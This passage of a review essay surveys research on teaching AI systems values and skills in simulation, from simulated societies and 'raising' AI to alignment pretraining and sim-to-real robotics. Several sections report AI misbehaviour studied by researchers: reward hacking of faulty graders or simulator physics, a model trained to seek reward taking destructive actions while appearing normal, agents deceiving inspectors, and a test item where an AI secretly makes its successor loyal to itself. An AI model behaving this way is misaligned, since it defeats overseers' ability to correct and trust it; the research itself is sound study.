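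With only a memory of the last ten discussions, the newcomer's accuracy stayed below 30%, and even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed to follow the rules. The researchers then added a normative module, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message to suit the community. They tried four designs. The most successful rewrote messages to resemble the residents', and its messages followed the rule 61% of the time on average. The other three first tried to put the rule into words, in one case by comparing accepted messages with rejected ones.

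Some failures had little to do with working out a group's rules. Modules succeeded 61% of the time when a rule required a symbol or fixed phrase, but only 17% of the time when it required an exact count. A model may know that it has to write "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Other failures are harder to explain. One module began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

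In the most revealing test, individual residents had habits that nobody enforced. If one resident always writes in lower case, but the other doesn't and is never shut out, a careful observer can tell that lower case isn't the rule. The modules rarely made this distinction. Those that followed the true rule most often also copied the most habits. In one community, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description of the rule also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements.

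Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving residents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The newcomer knew about the limit and could have dropped the sonnet, but with the strongest module model, Gemma 4 31B, its accuracy and its obedience to the rule both fell by more than half. Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage, according to research that Wynn and colleagues cite.

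This is good evidence that current models imitate a group without understanding which of its habits matter, at least when the rules are arbitrary and the only penalty is silence. Real groups often explain their norms, and many of those norms have reasons a model could guess. The models also weren't trained on the task. An agent that practised in thousands of simulated communities, each with different rules, might learn to tell norms from habits, and formal problems offer no obvious equivalent.

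Even an agent that learned social norms perfectly would need to get its values from somewhere else. In a sales team that routinely misleads pensioners, a newcomer with excellent normative competence would soon learn to mislead them too.

### Whether the society only repeats itself

If every member of a simulated society is a language model, its members can draw only on what those models already contain. A hundred agents played by GPT-4 don't provide a hundred independent opinions, and if GPT-4 misunderstands a mourning custom, neighbouring agents are unlikely to correct it. Liu and colleagues concede that their simulation may mainly reflect mainstream judgments.

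Stable Alignment also set much of the standard in its instructions, which told the agents that an answer fitting social values would be harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. The agents could work out how to apply this standard to a cash register, but they had little opportunity to arrive at a different one.

The results for other models fit the objection. Stable Alignment raised the rating of LLaMA's answers from 4.34 to 7.30, but it raised the larger PaLM 2 model only from 7.33 to 7.55. No trained model matched ChatGPT, which had served as the observer and scored 7.72. We would expect this pattern if the society mostly passed on standards that stronger models already had. But when the researchers limited the society to models made without a reward model, such as the older GPT-3 release, the trained model scored 7.31 instead of 7.35, so copying the most carefully trained agents can't explain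 the improvement.

Training that repeats what GPT-4 already knows may still teach LLaMA something new. A model may also judge answers better than it writes them, in which case criticism and revision can help it act on what it knows. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that such training can help. GPT-4o supplied both the example conversations and the reward labels, yet the much smaller trained model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios when talking to GPT-4o, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. But GPT-4o also did the scoring, so the result shows only that the smaller model did better by GPT-4o's standard.

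The objection has less force where something other than a language model decides what happens or what counts as good.

| Experiment | What the models supply | What comes from outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Jiminy Cricket | The conscience's judgments | Human-written games and labels |
| MACHIAVELLI | Most labels | Human-written stories |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers, criticism and ratings | Questions and the definition of a good answer |
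| Tennant and colleagues | The moves of learning players | Payoffs, moral rules and the copying opponent |
| Yu and colleagues | Conversations and rewards | Scenarios, the scoring scheme and human scores at the end |
| Wynn and colleagues | The residents' reasoning | The secret rules and the conditions for exclusion |

A method can also lose outside information as it develops. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) builds on Tennant and colleagues' work but replaces the moral reward for actions with a score for moral reasoning. The payoffs still come from the game, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigns the moral score, and nobody has checked its scores against people's judgments.

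An AI can also learn about social norms from their consequences. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 25 GPT-4o agents in a community with three factories and used instructions to strengthen or weaken particular values. Each agent had to consume about one unit of resources a day or die. GPT-4o chose what the agents said and did, but the simulator calculated who had enough to eat. When the researchers removed benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. Removing respect for tradition unexpectedly made the community do better, with a brief boom before the population stabilized.

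Nobody wrote these outcomes into the agents' instructions, so a society of language models can produce information that its members didn't start with. But this information is about one particular economy. At their starting capacities, the factories produce less than 25 units a day no matter how the agents divide the work, so they can't feed all 25 agents for long. Benevolence might matter less, and tradition more, in a world with plenty. The agents' values also came from instructions, not training, so the experiment shows how values affect a community, but not that agents would learn those values by living there.

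## Whether a good upbringing in simulation would make an AI care

Children who grow up among decent people often become decent themselves, and several researchers have proposed giving an AI a similar upbringing. One proposal is to reward agents for cooperating in a simulated world. Another is to raise agents in simulated societies and test them for altruism. A third is to rewrite a language model's training text as the story of a life among other people. Any of these would probably teach an AI a lot about others, but it is less clear whether it would make the AI care about them.

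### Three plans for raising an AI

The first of the 11 proposals Hubinger compares would train agents by RL in an environment where honesty, cooperation and accepting correction help them succeed. The environment would imitate the evolutionary pressures that made humans fairly cooperative. Designers could also reward the agents directly for following human instructions. Before deploying an agent, people would examine its inner workings for signs of deception and start again if they found any.

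The plan works only if the behaviour that earns the most reward in this environment is the behaviour the designers wanted. Hubinger thinks this would be hard to know in advance, because the results of many agents adapting to each other are difficult to predict. An agent rewarded for obeying might become sincerely obedient, or it might obey to get more resources. He expects inspectors to have a reasonable chance of noticing an agent with a slightly wrong aim, but a poor chance of catching one that is trying to deceive them.

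In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes raising small societies of agents in simulated worlds, or "simboxes". The agents would grow up, compete and cooperate without knowing that anyone was watching. Human judges would score how they treated each other, but the scores would never reach the agents, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. In the hardest test, an agent that has won supreme power in its world must choose between keeping that power at the cost of everyone else's life and giving up its own life to bring the others back. Cannell also suggests letting the losers vote, by copying them out of several finished simulations and asking which winner's world they would rather live in.

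Religion would make altruism harder to test in these worlds, because an agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to behave well. Fear of a penalty causes the same problem in the test of the insurance seller. Cannell would therefore design worlds whose inhabitants expect no judgement, or expect one based on rules that have little to do with altruism.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) compares the values that developers now add after pre-training to a coating that comes off easily. It proposes having an existing model rewrite the pre-training text as the experience of one continuing "I". Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, a language model would read an account by someone who has sat down with the novel today. It might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Simple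 definitions of honesty would come early, then historical cases of corruption, then hard dilemmas in medicine and journalism.

Aydin and colleagues argue that if a model acquires all its knowledge and skills from the same first-person perspective, its values will be harder to separate from its skills. Their essay includes no experiments, and they present it as food for thought. They also concede that somebody would have to choose the values, that companies may prefer a base model they can adapt to any purpose, and that the method may not be enough by itself.

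One of their sample texts shows how careful the rewriting would have to be. The grandfather explains that if you are kind to others, they will be kind to you, and the "I" says that this makes sense. But that reason for being kind applies only to people who can return the favour.

### What a child brings to its upbringing

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to such plans with a story from an old science-fiction series. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through solid rock. Their captain removes the lever that switches this ability on and fits it to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would do nothing, because the machinery that made it work is still on the alien ship. Yudkowsky thinks that loving parents are like the lever, and that the machinery they depend on is in the child's brain.

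He supports this with a point from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat when the weather turns cold needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it also has to sense the cold and grow fur in response. Someone who saw only the weather and the coat might conclude that cold makes fur. Similarly, children who hear only a makeshift mixture of languages with little grammar grow up speaking a language with a full grammar, so they must be supplying something that their surroundings did not contain.

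If kindness in response to good parents works like the coat, designers who want it have to build both the kindness and a mechanism that produces it in response to the right treatment. Anyone who could do that could more easily build an AI that was kind however it was raised. A good upbringing also wouldn't change the goal of an AI that only wanted to make paperclips.

*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), cites the Soviet Union's attempt to produce a selfless "New Soviet Man", which failed because human nature was less malleable than the planners had assumed. Some children learn to be cruel and others learn to be kind, but the supplement argues that human brains are in some sense predisposed to both, so a different kind of learner might become neither.

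Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, makes the objection concrete by imagining a chess-learning program in a robot body, living with a loving family. The robot finds a chessboard and plays against itself for ten years. Despite having the same home and parents as a human child, it learns only about chess, because its learning rule responds to nothing else. Children play together largely because they want to, and that desire comes from within them. In the agent's loop, a hug is an observation, and it changes what the agent does only if the designers have made something about hugs affect the reward.

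Byrnes also explains how predicting human speech differs from growing up. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, while a model trained to predict what people say learns to produce those words where other people would be hungry. If its designers gave it a hunger signal of its own, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict what anyone else will say. Similarly, the model could learn to treat the "I" in Aydin and colleagues' rewritten text as another character whose words it predicts.

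The objection was stronger in 2008 than it is now. Yudkowsky imagined programmers having to write human reactions into an AI line by line, but a language model picks up many of them by predicting human writing. For example, it has to learn that people soften when thanked and bristle when insulted. The model may therefore already have a copy of some of the machinery that a good upbringing acts on in humans.

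The supplement replies that an AI that imitates a drunk doesn't become drunk. That is true, but drunkenness is a condition of the body, and caring in the sense used here need not be. If a model imitated a kind person in every situation, including those where it could gain from being unkind and nobody was checking, it would be kind in the sense that matters to the people around it. The main doubt is whether the model would keep imitating kindness in those situations.

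*If AIs are trained on human data*, from the same supplement, grants that human writing makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking. It compares the benefit to asking monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is enormously more likely but still has almost no chance of success. The comparison shows how small Yudkowsky and Soares think the target is, but it gives no evidence of its size.

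### Building in a concern for others

Designers could answer much of this objection by building in the drives as well as providing the upbringing. Byrnes accepts that this is possible, but points out that it gives up the original claim that upbringing alone would make an AI care.

Cannell's plan already includes such drives. He thinks agents that live among others will learn what the others value without special effort by designers, because they have to predict the others' behavior, but he doesn't expect them to start caring about those values on their own. His agents would begin with a selfish drive for empowerment, which he thinks any capable learner needs in order to explore and acquire skills. As they matured, designers would connect each agent's goals to its predictions of what others want, and concern for others would gradually take over from the selfish drive.

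It is hard to find where to connect an agent's motivation to its knowledge of what others want, because that knowledge forms somewhere among billions of artificial neurons, at a time nobody can predict. Cannell thinks evolution solved this with what he calls proxy matching. A newly hatched gosling, for example, has a crude innate detector for something like a mother. The detector responds at the same moments as the more detailed picture of her that the gosling is learning, so the two become linked. Because the detector is crude, a gosling will follow a farmer if he is the first large moving thing it sees. Engineers could take a shortcut by raising one generation of agents, locating the circuits that represent what others want, and building those circuits into the next generation.

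This is a design sketch, and much could go wrong. The engineers would have to identify the right circuits, and an agent that had spent its youth pursuing power would have to give it up. Cannell calls the balance between the selfish and altruistic stages tricky.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a very simple built-in concern. Their agents have to keep their energy near a healthy level, much as an animal has to eat. The agent's drive $D$ measures how far it is from that level, and its reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

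$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The first test copies an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at every step whether to eat it or pass it to a Partner who has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of falling to low at each step, and then stays low until the agent eats. In some versions, the researchers coupled the Possessor's drive to the Partner's:

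$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{partner}}$$

An agent's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner is starving. If the Possessor passes the food, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Without coupling, it gets nothing in return, so eating is better. With coupling, feeding the Partner also lowers the Possessor's drive by half of the Partner's 2.95 drop, or about 1.47. Passing the food then reduces the Possessor's drive by about 1.18 on average, while eating leaves it unchanged.

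Yoshida and Man compared agents that could observe the Partner's state, agents whose drive was coupled to it, and agents with both features or neither. They repeated the comparison in a corridor, where the Possessor had to carry food from one end to the other. In another version of the corridor test, the Possessor could not observe the Partner's energy directly. It saw only the Partner's outward expression, like a face, which it could learn to read from how its own expression varied with its own energy. The table shows how long the pair survived after this training.

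| Possessor | Average survival of the pair (steps) |
|---|---|
| Observes the Partner's expression or inferred state, no coupling | 342–356 |
| Coupled, but can't use the Partner's state to choose actions | 2,147 |
| Observes and coupled | 2,625–2,812 |

An agent that could see its Partner starving but had no stake in it learned to do nothing, so knowing was clearly separate from caring in this experiment. Knowledge still mattered once the concern was there: in the food-sharing test, coupled agents that couldn't observe the Partner gave food indiscriminately, while those that could observe it gave food when the Partner needed it.

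The result also counts against the argument by Christov-Moore and colleagues that an agent that can suffer damage and die gains a reason to protect others. In Yoshida and Man's most complex world, both agents could move about an open field, and one whose energy fell too low couldn't move again until the other fed it. Although both agents were vulnerable and depended on each other, neither learned to help without coupling. These are tiny worlds, though, and agents with longer lives and better memories might discover the value of mutual aid.

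The researchers chose the figure of 0.5, and an agent's experience could not change it. The coupled agents learned from experience how to act on their concern for the Partner, but the concern itself was built in. This supports Yudkowsky's account of where kindness comes from. It also shows that the missing machinery can be very simple, at least when the other party's needs amount to a single number.

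### Kind to whom

An AI could acquire a real concern for others and still be dangerous to people. Hubinger worries that agents trained to cooperate might cooperate with each other but not with us, much as people might not cooperate very well with aliens who were nothing like them. Members of a simulated society trade with each other, depend on each other and can punish each other, but the people who run the simulation are outside these relationships.

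Yoshida and Man's agents both showed the same expression for the same need, so the Possessor could understand the Partner by consulting its own experience. An agent that used this method on a person might wrongly assume that the person shared its needs, and interpret a nurse's tiredness as a need to recharge a battery.

A small simbox would be a poor test for this problem. In a village of similar agents, designers might catch one that exploited its neighbours, but they would learn little about how it treated outsiders. They would have to add strangers with different needs, who were too weak to threaten the agent and unable to return its help, and see how the agent treated them when its friends would benefit from their loss. Aydin and colleagues' approach does better in this respect, since the grandfathers, teachers and friends in their text are human.

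### Putting values into the pre-training text

Nobody has yet raised a model on a complete first-person life, but two experiments from 2026 tried to shape models' values during pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved well, while for others the same share showed AI systems behaving badly.

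The researchers tested the models on questions with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents described situations like those in most of the questions, but the researchers held out another 1,503 questions and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

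| Pre-training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Much of the benefit remained after later training. When the models had all received the same fine-tuning and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pre-trained on ordinary text.

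These are large effects, and the result on the unmatched questions shows that the model hadn't only memorised answers. But choosing between two written options mainly shows what the model predicts an AI assistant would do. That prediction may well shape its conduct, because the model goes on to act as an assistant, but the test doesn't show how it acts when it is working for a reward. The stories also described AI systems from the outside, so they gave the model examples of good character rather than an upbringing.

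*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) came closer to model raising, and three of the people behind that essay worked on it. The researchers had a language model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pre-training documents, half of which was harmful material. Each comment was inserted at a random point in a document and discussed the text up to that point in light of a written set of values. One model was trained on these comments throughout pre-training, and another only near the end. Both were then trained on the same conversations, written in the same reflective voice as the comments.

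The model that had the comments from the start followed the written values more closely and did better on moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. In one, an AI finds that someone has faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep the drug. Models that had the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. On risky choices in the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew with scale, from about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 for one with 3 billion trained on five times as much text.

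Starting early did not help with everything. Comments near the end of pre-training were at least as good as earlier ones at making a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Tice and colleagues likewise got most of their benefit from the last tenth of training. Perhaps a model can learn late how to answer a familiar kind of question but needs longer to change its priorities more broadly. The two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

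Minder and colleagues therefore give some support to two parts of the essay, the early start and the first-person voice. They did not test the order of lessons or the life among other people, which most resembles an upbringing. Their "I" comments on documents like a reader writing in the margin, but it has no family, and nobody in the text responds to what it does.

Some separate evidence supports using the first-person voice. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o write a person's immediate reactions to 173 everyday situations adapted from a psychiatrist's cases. Each reaction reflected one of six underlying beliefs. Models fine-tuned on the reactions could take on the belief behind them. But the researchers trained the models, and mostly tested them, in the role of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor,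 so the belief may belong to the role rather than to the model.

### What later training can undo

A good upbringing is of little use to an AI if later training undoes it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models values late in pre-training and then tried to dislodge them. The models' task was to choose ships for trading voyages. One group of models first read 190 million tokens (pieces of text) about dispatchers who followed a charter of egalitarian rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximised profit. All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of ship.

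In test cases where the two motives conflicted, the models usually acted on the motive their reading had taught. The charter models followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit models chose the profitable ship 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the job training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the opposite motive. After that, the charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit models chose profit only 46% of the time.

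In conversation, the charter models still knew the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. In another version, the researchers used RL for the job training and let the model reason before answering. It often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but it no longer followed the charter and picked the profitable ship instead.

Early training on the charter did help when later training was consistent with it. In another test, the job examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. A model previously trained on text about all seven followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model never trained on the charter. The gain was smaller when the text described those two rules without showing anyone following them. A supporter of model raising could also object that Baines and colleagues introduced the values late, whereas Minder and colleagues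 found that starting early matters. The same 164 examples would be a good test of a model trained on its values from the first token.

RL environments can teach such contrary lessons without anyone intending it. If an agent can earn reward by deceiving the program that marks its work, the environment teaches it to deceive, whatever else its designers put there. A simulated childhood would therefore need reliable marking as well as kind parents. Baines and colleagues compare their finding to work by Qi and colleagues in 2026, who trained a model nicknamed Hacker-Opus to seek reward. It took destructive actions to get reward but seemed no different from the comparison model in conversation, so an interview can fail to reveal serious misconduct that comes from a habit of chasing reward.

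Even perfect marking leaves it unclear what an agent has learned. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses a story that psychologists tell about a child whose parents punish her for stealing. She learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", since both lessons fit her experience. An agent that loses points whenever its simulated neighbours catch it stealing is in the same position, and its behaviour will not show what it learned until it has a chance to steal without being caught.

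### How many worlds would favour kindness

Designers might hope to avoid such ambiguities by finding a world that favours kindness strongly enough. In 2020, the safety researcher Richard Ngo asked a similar question about intelligence. He distinguished how much better a generally intelligent system would do in an environment than a narrow one from how easily training could produce general intelligence through small improvements. An environment might strongly reward general intelligence and still leave every learner with only a few specialised skills. Chess, Go and the computer game StarCraft had all looked like tests of general intelligence, but each had produced systems that could do little else.

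Ngo argues that the evolution of human intelligence without a designer is little evidence of how often this happens, because only creatures for whom it worked can ask the question. Human ancestors lived in large groups, hunted together, taught their children, watched for cheats and had nimble fingers, and perhaps several of these had to coincide. Even if other animals could have as many neurons as humans without extra weight or energy use, he expects that most species would still not develop advanced mathematics in a hundred million years.

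Language models have weakened the argument as it applies to intelligence. Ngo agreed at the time that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, and GPT-3's successors are far more general. The argument may apply better to benevolence.

General intelligence tends to earn more reward in a sufficiently varied world, but benevolence often earns no more than prudence. Among neighbours who meet every day and remember who cheated them, a caring agent and a calculating one will both share food and keep promises, so the rewards can't favour one over the other. They behave differently when someone is helpless or when nobody will find out what they did. The calculating agent usually earns more in those cases, unless the designers reward kindness there. If they do, a calculating agent that learns about the reward also has a reason to be kind.

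Human kindness is still some evidence that a natural environment can produce it. Ngo's point about observers is weaker here, because unkind creatures could also wonder where kindness came from, though perhaps only cooperative ones would develop the language to ask. Capuchin monkeys share food but are far from generally intelligent, so some forms of helping may be easier to evolve than mathematics. But evolution could change the monkeys' drives as well as their surroundings, and had millions of years to do so. To copy that process, designers would have to let the weight that Yoshida and Man fixed at 0.5 vary between generations of agents, and find a world where it rose, including towards strangers who could offer nothing in return.

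## From simulated bodies to real robots

A robot with the goal of looking after someone would still need the skill to carry a cup of tea across the room without dropping it. It can practise in a simulator, where dropping a cup does no damage and thousands of copies of the robot can train at once. But a policy that almost never drops the simulated cup may drop the real one, because every simulator gets some of the physics wrong.

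Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the mismatch between the two environments from the loss of performance it causes. They define the performance gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$G = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

where $J$ is its expected return in each environment. If the return is simply the success rate, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 60% on the robot has a gap of 30 points. A policy that always fails in both has a gap of zero, so the gap means little unless the real score comes with it.

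### Why a skill fails on the robot

Suppose an agent learns to push a cup along a table and let go at the right speed. The distance the cup slides is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed at release, $\mu$ is the friction between cup and table, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the simulator sets $\mu$ to 0.4, a cup released at one metre per second stops after 13 centimetres. If the real figure is 0.2, it slides 25 centimetres and may go over the edge.

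Real friction changes with speed, and a cup can stick, slip and stick again. To save computing time, most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and simplify the contact between them. They don't calculate how a sponge or a rubber fingertip squashes, so a grip that held in simulation can slip on a real robot.

Robots also fail because simulated motors usually respond at once, while real ones take time and have some slack in their gears. If a hand is moving at one metre per second and gets the command to stop 50 milliseconds late, it travels another five centimetres. Simple graphics also leave out glare and lens distortion, so a robot that learned to recognise cups without them may not find one on a sunny worktop.

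According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), engineers can often correct errors in the simulated robot's shape, joint limits and calibration by modelling the robot accurately. Errors in forces, such as friction, contact and motor lag, are harder to remove because simulators capture these effects only partly. The simulator in *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, had several of these errors at once. It could report an object's exact position, which a real hand has to estimate, and it left out the slack in the gears and the softness of materials.

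Training can make a simulator's small errors matter more. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may do well in simulation by exploiting them. If simulated fingers can sink slightly into a cup, for example, an agent may learn to rely on a grip that no real hand could copy. This is reward hacking that exploits faulty physics instead of a faulty marking program.

### Matching the simulator to the robot

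One remedy is to measure the real system and adjust the simulator until it behaves the same way, which engineers call system identification. They have the robot make some movements and record what happens, then run the same commands in the simulator and look for the settings that best reproduce the recording. A common way to write this is

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \left\| s_{t+1} - f_{\xi}(s_t, a_t) \right\|^2$$

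where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the recorded state and action at time $t$, and $f_\xi$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state when its settings (friction, mass, delay and so on) are $\xi$. In the example of the cup, one measured slide of 25 centimetres would be enough to correct the friction from 0.4 to 0.2.

This works only if some setting of the simulator comes close to reality. If the simulator treats a sponge as rigid, for example, no friction value will make it squash. Engineers can then train a neural network on the differences between the simulator's predictions and the recordings, and add its corrections to the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such corrections for soft robot arms and for the air forces on fast drones. Policies trained partly in simulation have also beaten human champions at drone racing, so the gap between simulation and reality is not always a serious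 obstacle. But the match between a simulator and a robot doesn't last, because gears wear and an ageing battery delivers less power.

Designers can also avoid relying on what they can't simulate well. Depth sensors, which measure how far away things are, usually transfer better than colour cameras, because distances are easier to simulate than the look of a room.

### Training in many simulators at once

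Domain randomisation takes a different approach. Designers stop looking for the one correct simulator and train the policy in many, each with its own friction, delays, masses and lighting. They look for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

where $p(\xi)$ is the range of settings they draw from and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in a simulator with settings $\xi$. The best policy is the one with the highest average.

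This changes what the agent learns. Suppose one policy flicks the cup along the table, and always succeeds when the friction is 0.4 but never when it is 0.3 or 0.2. Another keeps hold of the cup and succeeds 90% of the time at any friction. In a single simulator with friction 0.4, flicking does better, at 100% against 90%. If the three values are equally likely, flicking averages 33%, while keeping hold averages 90%. The robot therefore learns to keep hold of the cup, which works on the real table even though nobody has measured the table's friction.

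The designers still have to choose the range. If it is too narrow, the real world may lie outside it, and if it is too wide, the agent may learn to be slow and overcautious. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* that choosing well can take a lot of work.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) made this choice partly automatic. Training began with a single setting, and the program widened the ranges whenever the network performed well enough on the current ones. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to the hand and cube it was handling. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the network only had to control the fingers. On the real hand, it finished 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns, but only 20% with the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. The hand became a well-known demonstration that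 a network trained entirely in simulation could do delicate work, though it dropped the cube or got stuck in most attempts at the hardest scrambles.

### Adding real practice

More recent work often mixes simulated and real data. Maddukuri and colleagues train a policy to imitate demonstrations from both sources by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

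where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the policy's error in predicting the demonstrated actions, and $\alpha$ is the chance that a training example comes from the simulator. *HyperSim* (2026), which uses the same formula, notes that $\alpha = 1$ means training on simulation alone, and recommends a value slightly below that.

The weighting matters because simulated data are far more plentiful. One of the collections that Maddukuri and colleagues used has 72,000 simulated demonstrations of kitchen tasks, generated from a few dozen human ones per task. They had 50 real demonstrations of each kitchen task. If each example were equally likely to be drawn from a pool of 72,000 simulated and 50 real ones, less than 0.1% of the examples used in training would be real. With $\alpha = 0.9$, 10% would be real.

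Researchers tested a robot arm on kitchen tasks, such as moving objects from the counter to the sink, and a humanoid on tabletop tasks, such as pouring a ball from a cup into a bowl. Adding simulated data to the real training data improved performance on the real tasks by an average of 38%. The simulations didn't have to match the real rooms closely.

*Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) compares training a robot hand on simulated demonstrations, real ones and both. The task was to turn and move five objects. The real hand's average success rate was 32.0% after training on simulated demonstrations alone, 54.0% after training on real ones alone and 71.3% after training on both. For one object, the success rate with real demonstrations alone levelled off at 73.3% after about 200 demonstrations, while the mixture reached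 93.3%. Simulated demonstrations therefore improved the average result here when added to real ones, though they were a poor replacement for them. They did not help with one object, whose shape was too awkward for the gripper.

### Whether a simulator picks the right policy

Developers also use simulators to decide which policy to put on a robot. A laboratory may have hundreds of policies to compare and only a few robots, which *X2Real* (2026) gives as a main reason for testing in simulation. For this purpose, the simulator only has to rank the policies correctly.

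Researchers usually report the correlation between simulated and real scores. *WorldComposer* (2026) tested four kinds of policy on three tasks. *SimFoundry* (2026) tested five general-purpose policies on four easier tasks and three fine-tuned policies on three harder tasks. It also ran the same policies in an earlier simulator, *PolaRiS* (2025). *RoboWorld* (2026) compared its scores for eight policies with those on a public leaderboard of real-robot tests.

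| Simulator | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | 0.989 |
| *SimFoundry* | 0.911 |
| *WorldComposer* | 0.91 |
| *PolaRiS*, as tested for *SimFoundry* | below about 0.32 |

The last figure isn't a fair measure of PolaRiS, because the comparison left out a step. Its developers normally give each policy a little training on simulated data first, so that the simulator's unfamiliar look doesn't impair the policy's performance.

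Policies can do much worse on the robot than in simulation even when the correlation between simulated and real success rates is high. If three policies succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time in simulation and 45%, 35% and 25% on the robot, the correlation is 1, but each policy succeeds half as often on the robot. In the *WorldComposer* results, however, simulated and real success rates were close to equal. Policies scored slightly higher in the simulator from *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) than on the real robot from the same starting positions. Those positions came from the range of situations the simulator had learned from, so the test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

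Another metric, mean maximum rank violation, measures how large the ranking errors are in terms of real performance. For each policy, researchers take the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy the simulator misranked against it, then average these differences over all the policies. For *SimFoundry* the figure was 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points if the scores are success rates. When that simulator put two policies in the wrong order, it usually made little difference which one the developers chose.

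Tests on real robots can also rank policies wrongly. *RoboArena* (2025), the leaderboard that *RoboWorld* tried to predict, found that the usual kind of test, with a few tasks in a few rooms, ranked general-purpose policies less reliably than comparisons spread over many places. Its reference ranking took 4,284 trials. *RoboWorld* reproduced the leaderboard with about 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip, but it covered only eight policies and relied on GPT-4o to judge the simulated attempts. Some simulators have been checked much less. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) could compare its simulator with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both.

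### Worlds generated from video

*RoboWorld* and the *Interactive World Simulator* have no hand-written physics. They are learned world models, networks that predict what a camera would see next from what it has seen so far and what the agent does:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the picture at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. When an agent pulls a drawer handle, the model generates a picture of an open drawer because drawers in its training videos behaved that way. Nobody has to program the drawer, but nothing guarantees that it will contain the same spoons when the agent looks again.

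Google DeepMind's Genie models do this for almost any scene a user can describe. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a model that turned a written prompt into a world that a user could move through at 24 frames per second. Its successor, Genie 4, came out on 27 October 2026 as a preview for a small group of testers, and adds sound and characters who move and talk. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes.

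Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists agent training as a future application and describes the work on robots as early exploration. It also reports that objects can change or drift over time, and that interactions between several independent agents are still hard to model. A two-minute world could be long enough to practice picking up a cup, but it is far too short for the upbringing that Cannell proposed.

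### New games and new rooms

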